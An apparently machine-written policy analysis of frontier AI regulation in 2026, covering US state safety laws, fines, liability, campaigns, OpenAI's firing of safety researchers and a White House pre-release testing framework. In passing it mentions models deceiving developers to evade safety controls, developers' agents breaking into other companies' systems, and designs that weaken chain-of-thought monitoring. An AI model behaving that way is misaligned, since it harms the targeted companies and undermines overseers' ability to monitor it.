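| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general, with a new office that can write rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
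| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028, with a few from 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the duties under SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and report on each new frontier model before deploying it. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

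All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Such incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A hijacked website might not qualify. Legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis.

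Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that SB 53 also penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. A voluntary threshold can therefore become enforceable once a company writes it into its framework. The company still chooses the wording, though, and in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for the law and kept another "for real".

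New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents, rather than SB 53's 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that large developers will pay for this oversight and that legislators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from the final version.

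Illinois SB 315 restored the audits. From 1 January 2027, developers must file annual disclosure statements, and the law will forbid materially false claims about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework. Most other duties start on 1 January 2028, including 72-hour incident reports. From that date, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The National Law Review describes these as audits of whether a developer follows its safety framework. If auditors read the law that way, a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

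None of the three state laws requires official approval before a release. Two federal bills introduced in July 2026 would add to these laws. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and set a uniform national standard, while the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. Neither had become law by late November, according to a summary of a post by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had improved the chances of safety legislation.

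### When a fine is large enough

A company that weighs only money complies with a law when this condition holds:

cost of complying < probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Suppose complying costs $10 million and a company that doesn't comply has a 10% chance of paying the maximum penalty. SB 53's maximum for one violation is $1 million, so the expected penalty is $0.1 million, a hundredth of the cost of complying. For a company with a turnover of, say, $20 billion, the EU's maximum is 3% of turnover, or $600 million, so the expected penalty is $60 million. On these numbers, the company would obey the European law and ignore the Californian one.

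Better detection would not make the company comply with the Californian law, because even a certain fine of $1 million is cheaper than complying. Under the European rule, the company complies once the probability of the maximum fine exceeds about 1.7%.

California considered much larger penalties. SB 1047, which legislators passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed, tied its fines to the cost of the computing power used for a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the maximum as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. An early version of SB 53 capped fines at $10 million.

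| Maximum penalty | Amount | Expected penalty at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| SB 53, early version | $10 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, later violation | $3 million | $0.3 million |
| SB 1047, first violation, computing cost of $1 billion (invented) | $100 million | $10 million |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $20 billion (invented) | $600 million | $60 million |

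These results depend heavily on the $10 million figure. Posting a safety framework that a company has already written might cost less than $0.1 million, in which case SB 53's fine is big enough. Holding back a finished model could cost far more. The company with a $20 billion turnover would lose about $19 million a week if a delay cut its sales by 5%, and the loss would exceed even the expected European fine after little more than three weeks. Fines of this size may be enough to get companies to produce documents and reports but not to delay a flagship model, which helps explain why Amodei wants regulators who can block one.

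The condition also leaves out several reasons to comply. A company that misses ten reports could face ten penalties. A court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, which a company can't treat as a one-off expense. The EU AI Act lets the Commission restrict or recall a model, so a company risks losing European sales as well as paying a fine. Customers and investors may also avoid a company that has broken a safety law, even if the fine is trivial.

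Binding law can also influence a developer's staff. Many engineers and lawyers obey the law because it is the law, and a manager who would overrule a colleague's safety concern may hesitate to tell her to break a statute. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report violations, which should make detection more likely, though legislators removed contractors from that protection.

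However, a regulator with few staff may open few cases, and the law rarely requires judges to impose the maximum penalty. The enforcement record is still too short to estimate the probability of a penalty under these laws, though California has sued OpenAI and the AI Office has sent requests for information.

### Suing after the harm

Liability law lets an injured person, or sometimes a state, sue the developer for compensation, usually under general rules much older than AI. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In a product liability case, the claimant may instead argue that the design was defective or that the developer failed to warn users.

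American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by a formula associated with Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would remove a 1% chance of a $5 billion accident. The expected harm is $50 million, so a company that omits the safeguard is negligent. The safeguard saves the company money if victims always sue and win, but if they recover their losses only one time in ten, the company's expected liability falls to $5 million and omitting the safeguard is cheaper.

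Lawsuits have some advantages over fines. Damages grow with the harm, whereas SB 53's penalty is capped at $1 million per violation. A victim can sue without persuading an attorney general to act, and can obtain internal documents through the court process. A developer that fears a lawsuit also has a reason to fix dangers that no legislator thought of.

The obvious weakness of liability is that compensation normally comes after someone has suffered. It can also be hard to prove which model helped a hacker, or that the hacker would have failed without it. In the worst accidents, the damage may exceed what the company can pay. If a developer worth $100 billion risks causing $1 trillion of damage, the threat of being sued gives it reason to weigh only a tenth of that harm.

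Liability also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about risks, and a disclosure law counters this by requiring them to publish information about those risks. In a passage thezvi quotes, Amodei wants both liability and a disclosure law. He argues that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, that complying with an AI statute should not excuse them, and that liability alone will not ensure safety. thezvi agrees on each point.

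### Cost, timing, conflicting laws and China

Opponents worry that safety rules will protect the large companies now asking for them. Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because audits and paperwork are fixed costs that a big laboratory can absorb and a startup can't. The arithmetic supports him up to a point, since a hypothetical $10 million compliance cost is 0.05% of a $20 billion turnover but 20% of a $50 million one.

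Supporters reply that the state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, and that Amodei's proposal covers only frontier developers. This is a good answer to the claim that startups must hire auditors, but a less complete one to concerns about indirect costs. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. The National Law Review expects business customers to demand audit summaries and incident notices in their contracts, and a small company that builds on a frontier model could face the same demands.

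The exemption also leaves out smaller models, which VandeHei and Allen note have long worried safety advocates, especially those that people can download and alter. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models but strengthen the cost objection. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks attacked one proposed cutoff because it was about one-hundredth of the computing power behind leading models.

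A second objection is that legislators are acting too early. In May 2025 Sacks accepted that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries but said that "there's simply no evidence" for the level of alarm, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). Rules written before there is evidence could lock in the wrong test or threshold. This argument became weaker in 2026, when developers' own agents broke into other companies' systems. It also applies less to disclosure requirements, which help officials find out whether stricter rules are needed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* follows this order, supporting transparency laws first and then arguing that the pace of progress had made them insufficient.

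Requiring approval before release is harder to justify. Sacks compares it to a queue at a motor vehicle office and says that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products. Current state laws create no such queue, but Amodei's proposal might, unless testers had enough staff and a deadline. Delay can also harm people if the delayed model would have helped doctors or defended computer systems.

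Conflicting state laws are a smaller problem than Trump suggested in December 2025, when he signed an executive order against state AI rules and warned that a patchwork could stifle the industry. An incident reportable within 15 days in California may be reportable within 72 hours in New York, but a company can meet both deadlines by working to the shorter one. Mondaq considers the three states' core duties similar enough for a single compliance programme, and New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's.

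The remaining dispute is over whether states may go further than federal law. Congress could set one national standard that states cannot exceed, or it could set a minimum. Amodei prefers the minimum, and Anthropic opposes any override of state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as the one Anthropic has proposed.

The objection about China carries the most weight with the current administration. Sacks says China will win if American models have to wait for approval. Amodei accepts part of this and opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might get ahead. He proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and on China's remote access to data centres. Like Amodei, thezvi thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions.

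How much binding rules would reduce American developers' lead over their Chinese competitors depends on how long the rules delay American developers, the size of the lead, and whether export controls slow those competitors. A duty to report an incident within 15 days would use up almost none of the lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days after each major advance could use up a good deal of it, particularly if AI systems do much of the research that has to wait.

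## The case for direct engagement with developers

The state laws leave most decisions about how to build a model to its developer. Advocates of direct engagement would rather deal with the people who make those decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 6,600 positions in total in 2025, and few of the people in those jobs decide what to train or when to release it. A company can change a policy within days if somebody convinces or worries its chief executive.

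Insiders also learn of some problems before anyone outside could test or regulate them. For example, safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. In summer 2026 staff at some AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer while writing less of it down. A legislator would probably not have heard of such a design until a company had already built it. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar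 proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

What they achieved is less clear. In October OpenAI's research leaders agreed that keeping models monitorable requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. But OpenAI had fired Balesni by then, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that it had also recently changed its models' architecture so that they can think for longer between pieces of written reasoning, which may make them harder to oversee.

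### Cooperation and confrontation

One informal list gives 15 ways to influence frontier AI companies, of which only two, regulating and suing, depend on legal compulsion. The others include taking a job at a company, selling it chips, insuring it and competing with it. The list's author spent a day on it and did not assess how effective each method is, so it shows the range of options but is not evidence that any of them works.

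Some of these methods are cooperative, such as taking a job at a developer. Employees can influence many small decisions that outsiders never see, like what a monitoring system flags. Their bargaining power comes from being hard to replace. They risk speeding up the work they were worried about, or gradually coming to share their employer's view of it.

Outsiders can also make the safer choice cheaper by building something the company needs, such as a monitoring tool or a dataset for training safer behaviour. Suppose a company thinks a safeguard is worth $2 million but would have to spend $10 million to develop it. If a nonprofit gives away a version that costs $1 million to install, the company has a reason to adopt it even without the threat of a fine.

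Advisers have less to offer, mainly knowledge and a good reputation. They can refuse to lend their name to a bad plan, or criticise it publicly, but the company can usually find another adviser. Governments are in a stronger position when they ask politely, because everyone knows they could legislate. Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* gives two examples. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and Rishi Sunak's government in Britain obtained access for its AI Safety Institute to test models before release. (Whether companies keep such promises is a separate question.)

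Confrontational methods work by making refusal damaging or embarrassing for a company. Staff can protest, leak or resign, and a company that loses experienced researchers may also fall behind a rival. Customers can boycott a product. Shareholders can file motions, but most in the United States are only advisory. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold a majority of the votes, so a motion they oppose can't pass, though it can embarrass management or show that large investors are unhappy.

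Organised campaigns combine these methods. Typically, a group with permanent staff picks one company, makes a specific demand in a private meeting, and escalates to petitions, protests and bad publicity if the company refuses. AI has plenty of research institutes that advise companies and a few protest groups that want training stopped altogether. It has fewer groups that run campaigns like this, although such groups have the best record in other industries.

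### Eggs and boycotts

Animal welfare groups spent about a decade pressing food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of this work, counted about 3,000 new corporate animal welfare policies in ten years. Almost 1,000 companies had fulfilled their cage-free pledges, or 88% of those whose pledges were due by the end of the previous year.

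That is a high rate for promises made under pressure from campaigners, though it somewhat overstates the campaigns' success. It leaves out companies whose deadlines had not arrived, and the more reluctant companies may have chosen later deadlines. Several American states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so some of the change was due to law.

Boycotts have a more mixed record. Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, studied boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005. He found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of press coverage, and when their sales or reputation were already declining. This suggests that the main threat is often to the company's reputation, and that a boycott can succeed even if few customers take part.

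The egg campaigns and King's findings both fit a simple condition. A company that weighs only money gives in when:

cost of holding out > cost of giving in

A restaurant chain that gives in to campaigners pays somewhat more for one ingredient, a modest cost that is easy to estimate. An AI company that delays a model may lose its lead, and nobody can say in advance how much that would cost. In the earlier invented example, a month's delay cost a company $200 million if it waited alone and $20 million if its rival waited too. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year. To match the cost of waiting alone, campaigners would need about 833,000 subscribers to cancel for a year, but if both companies waited, they would need only about 83,000 at each. The true numbers would be higher, because the company would also save on computing when subscribers left. Even so, campaigners would find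 it much easier to move two rivals together than one alone, provided that each rival trusts the other to wait.

Competition can also help campaigners. If a month's delay costs an AI company $200 million, anyone who can credibly threaten to cause that delay has $200 million of bargaining power. A few dozen key researchers might be able to do so, but most customers could not, which is a reason to expect staff to have more influence over AI companies than consumers do.

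King's conditions only partly apply. AI companies get heavy press coverage, and several had damaged their reputations by autumn 2026, but demand for their products was still growing.

The egg campaigners' demands may be the hardest part of their approach to copy, because they were easy to check. An inspector can see whether a supplier's hens are in cages. "Submit to outside audits" is much vaguer until someone specifies the auditor, the models, the level of access and the date, and a company can accept the vague version without changing much. AI campaigners could still copy the practice of winning specific, dated pledges and publishing who has kept them.

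### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In 2018, Google staff demanded that the company leave Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify drone video with AI. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises research on how they succeeded. Workers first leaked information about the project to the media, then signed an open letter against it after the stories appeared. More than 3,000 people signed, and about a dozen resigned.

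In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles in which the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would continue other work with the military.

The protest seems to have had a large counterfactual effect on Google, because management had chosen to take the contract and gave it up only after the protest. The contract was also small for a company of Google's size, while thousands of unhappy engineers were a serious problem, so the cost condition also suggests a large effect. The effect on the military was smaller, because Project Maven continued without Google, and Palantir, a defence software company, took on a large part of it.

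Google deleted the weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google could drop the pledge without anyone's permission, but the pledge had lasted almost 80 months, longer than the 60-month period in the earlier comparison of testing and law. The protest led to several years of restraint at one company, until management decided that this no longer suited it.

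Staff may also have lost some of their power since 2018. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) describes an anonymous letter in which Google and Amazon workers pressed their employers to cancel a contract with Israel. The companies kept the contract. The paper also cites some non-academic evidence that large AI companies have recently taken on more military work with less resistance from workers.

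### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 one disclosure changed OpenAI's treatment of departing employees in less than a week. Employees received much of their pay as equity, a financial stake in the company. On 17 May Kelsey Piper, then a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

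The next day, Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave it related powers. By 23 May OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless the promise was mutual.

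No new law or test result prompted OpenAI to drop the terms, which makes this one of the clearest successes for direct engagement in AI. It was also an easy concession, because it did not delay a product or help a rival, and keeping the terms would have made it harder to recruit the researchers OpenAI wanted.

The change let former staff speak about how OpenAI builds its models, though it didn't by itself make any model safer. In October 2026, Balesni and two other researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's leadership about a week after they were dismissed. Under the old terms, they might have had to choose between writing it and keeping their equity.

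### A customer who wanted fewer safeguards

Powerful customers can also push a developer to loosen its safeguards. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a private supplier decide which military uses to allow. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), negotiations broke down, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and military contractors had to cut commercial ties with it.

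A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for how it fights wars. A commander may also worry that a supplier will change a model in the middle of an operation. But choosing another supplier would have dealt with both concerns. The broader measures fit what the Global Network Initiative calls jawboning, in which a government threatens a company or withholds benefits to make it change its models.

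Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| Legal basis | Court | Ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal district court, San Francisco | Unlawful, 27 August | Permanently blocked |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld 2–1, 25 September | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

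In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she pointed out a contradiction in Hegseth calling the company a risk days after he had proposed using emergency powers to compel it to supply its technology, which would have treated it as essential to national security. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor.

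The Washington judges said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions but were applying a different law. In their view, that law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use such restrictions to block work the contract allowed.

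On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

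The pressure does not seem to have changed Anthropic's position on the two restrictions. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on television that the company still refused to do what the department needed. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which would make the limits broader than the two at the centre of the court cases.

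Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the exclusion has lost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed. But Anthropic had other customers and investors. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that the company also signed a deal in October giving civilian agencies a 40% discount. A smaller company that depended on military work might have given in.

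The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic. It used the company's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, and in September it was still moving classified work off Claude, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. OpenAI says its own contracts with the department forbid mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, in a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that resemble those it fought Anthropic over, and the quarrel may have been as much about who controls the limits as about what they forbid.

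### Capture and dependence on access

Critics of direct engagement worry that people who work closely with a company will be reluctant to criticize it. An adviser who wants to be invited back may soften a report, and a company can advertise the relationship as proof of its good intentions. Employees have an even stronger reason to stay quiet, since their pay depends on the company's success.

The developer also decides what its partners can see. When OpenAI let METR investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the company's vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders away from its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says he raised concerns internally that METR would not get enough access. METR later said that OpenAI had redacted some of what it could share from a separate pilot, in which METR assessed the company's safety systems. Anthropic's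 arrangement with METR excludes subjects such as model architectures because of the risk of leaks. That is a reasonable commercial precaution, but model architecture is the subject that worried Greenblatt and Balesni.

Advocates can reply that limited access is much better than none. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was narrow, yet its report alarmed the public and helped start a national debate about AI safety. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly days after reading it. METR also disclosed the redactions in the later pilot, so readers knew something was missing.

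A division of labour between groups also reduces the danger of capture. In the egg campaigns, some groups kept friendly relations with companies while others organised protests, so the friendly groups did not have to make every threat themselves. This works only if the confrontational groups have independent funding and can get reliable information without the company's permission. In AI, much of that information comes from insiders, who can lose their jobs for sharing it.

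### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, and Wang had signed the 2026 employees' letter asking for slower AI development.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. They said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns and had supported the researchers' work.

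The company did have a leak to investigate. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had published a story about a new technique that made GPT-6 Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Security staff suspected that Greenblatt was the source, asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had talked to him through disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

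The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports Korbak's account that, when dismissing him, OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job" and said he believed the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. He also says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it first.

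Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked, and that she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, but it is unclear what was.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing OpenAI's evidence. The company may have good reasons to withhold it, since publishing it could expose private messages or the secrets it was trying to protect. But Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would also have reason to deny it, so the remaining staff can't learn much from the denial. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, and expects people at OpenAI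 to speak less freely whatever the truth is. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. An earlier case may add to that fear. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that in April 2024 OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak that he disputed.

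The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from outside oversight. It did not withdraw entirely, since it had limited agreements with four evaluators in November. Retaliation also does not always silence people, and these researchers became far better known after OpenAI fired them. But they lost access to the chief scientist, the board member and the internal channel, which had been their main source of influence.

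Existing law offers limited help. SB 53 protects some employees who report violations, but Korbak and Balesni lost their jobs in a dispute over conversations with nonprofit researchers. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would be a small burden on OpenAI and would give both sides a definite standard to cite in a future dispute.

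## The case that each lever depends on the others

The clear rules that Korbak wants would help only if outside evaluators asked good questions and companies had some reason not to rewrite the rules after an awkward answer. People who think the levers work only in combination see many such dependencies. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, mentions that developers often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed so that government testers can examine them thoroughly. CAISI gets those versions only because developers agree to provide them. Legislators need results like CAISI's to know what to require, and a company has more reason to cooperate with testers if it expects that refusing would lead to a law.

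Long before anyone applied this argument to AI, political scientists studied when evidence changes policy, and other researchers studied whether companies keep voluntary promises without a threat of law.

### When a test result changes policy

In the late 1970s John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on American health and transport policy. He wanted to know why some ideas get serious attention and others don't. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three streams that run mostly independently of one another. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials think they must act on, often because of a disaster or a bad statistic. In the policy stream, specialists refine solutions, sometimes for years before anybody wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

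Kingdon argued that policy changes when somebody joins a recognized problem, a proposal and favorable politics during a brief opening, which he called a policy window. On this account, a test result matters if a workable proposal already exists when the result arrives and the people in office can accept it. A more alarming result might achieve nothing if it came a year earlier, before those conditions were met.

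Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed issues such as nuclear power and pesticides over decades. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they described long periods of little change broken by short bursts of major change, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Politicians can attend to only a few issues at once, so they usually leave each issue to a small group of specialists who share a favourable view of it. For years, the accepted view of nuclear power was that it was cheap and modern. Bad news accumulates without much effect until the accepted view changes. Critics then take the issue to a different committee, agency or court, and as it gets attention, it attracts more.

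If Baumgartner and Jones are right, policy doesn't respond in proportion to the evidence. Nine worrying test results may have no effect, and a tenth that is no worse than the others may set off a larger response than it justifies.

Paul Sabatier paid more attention to what people already believe. His advocacy coalition framework, which he published in 1988 and developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, sorts officials, researchers, journalists and lobbyists into rival coalitions that last a decade or more. Members of a coalition give way on details, such as where to set a threshold, when the evidence goes against them. They rarely change their minds about whether the government should restrain an industry at all. Policy on that question tends to shift only when something outside the field, like an election or a recession, changes who has power. Sabatier would therefore expect a test result to affect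 details first. The result is most likely to persuade the other side if it is quantitative, the conflict is not too bitter, and experts from both coalitions respect whoever ran the test.

### From Claude Mythos to an unpublished framework

The US government spent more than a year removing constraints on AI developers. Then, between April and August 2026, it set up a scheme for examining their models before release. Dated documents exist for most of the steps.

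Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, described an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to 11 partner organisations, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. It was also discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials.

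British government testers confirmed part of this. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that in these tests Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and took over a whole simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had taken over the network before, although it had no active defenders or security monitoring. Some people still suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe.

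On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to NIST, CAISI renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, which dates from July 2025. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* traces CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic back to August 2024. Government testing therefore began long before Anthropic announced Mythos, four weeks before the new agreements. Mythos may have hurried those agreements along, but NIST doesn't mention it in the notice.

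The administration then considered going further. The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, compared the plan to the approval of new drugs, according to Jordamøn (2026) in *LLMs on Lockdown*, a newsletter by a pseudonymous writer. In late May, Trump abruptly postponed signing an executive order. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical to the one he eventually signed. One important difference is that the draft gave the government 90 days with a new model, compared with 30 in the final version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

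Trump signed that version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme through which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model. That period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. Press accounts usually count the 30 days back from public release, which could be later. The order rules out using this section of it to create compulsory licensing.

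The order doesn't mention Mythos either, so the link between the two rests on outside accounts. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* connects the order with concern about models that find flaws in crucial systems, and gives Mythos as its example. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, by the law firm Lewis Brisbois, also identifies the arrival of new frontier models as the catalyst. The order's text gives these accounts some support because it includes early access for trusted partners, which Anthropic had just arranged through Project Glasswing. The resemblance doesn't prove that officials copied Anthropic's arrangement, but they had been talking to the company at the time.

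On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* dates the end of the ban to 30 June. Around then, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whom officials approved one by one, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*.

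The White House finished the voluntary framework on schedule and presented it to companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, but tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios, reports that three of those companies had commented on a draft. They may both be right if the White House changed the draft afterwards or withheld parts of it.

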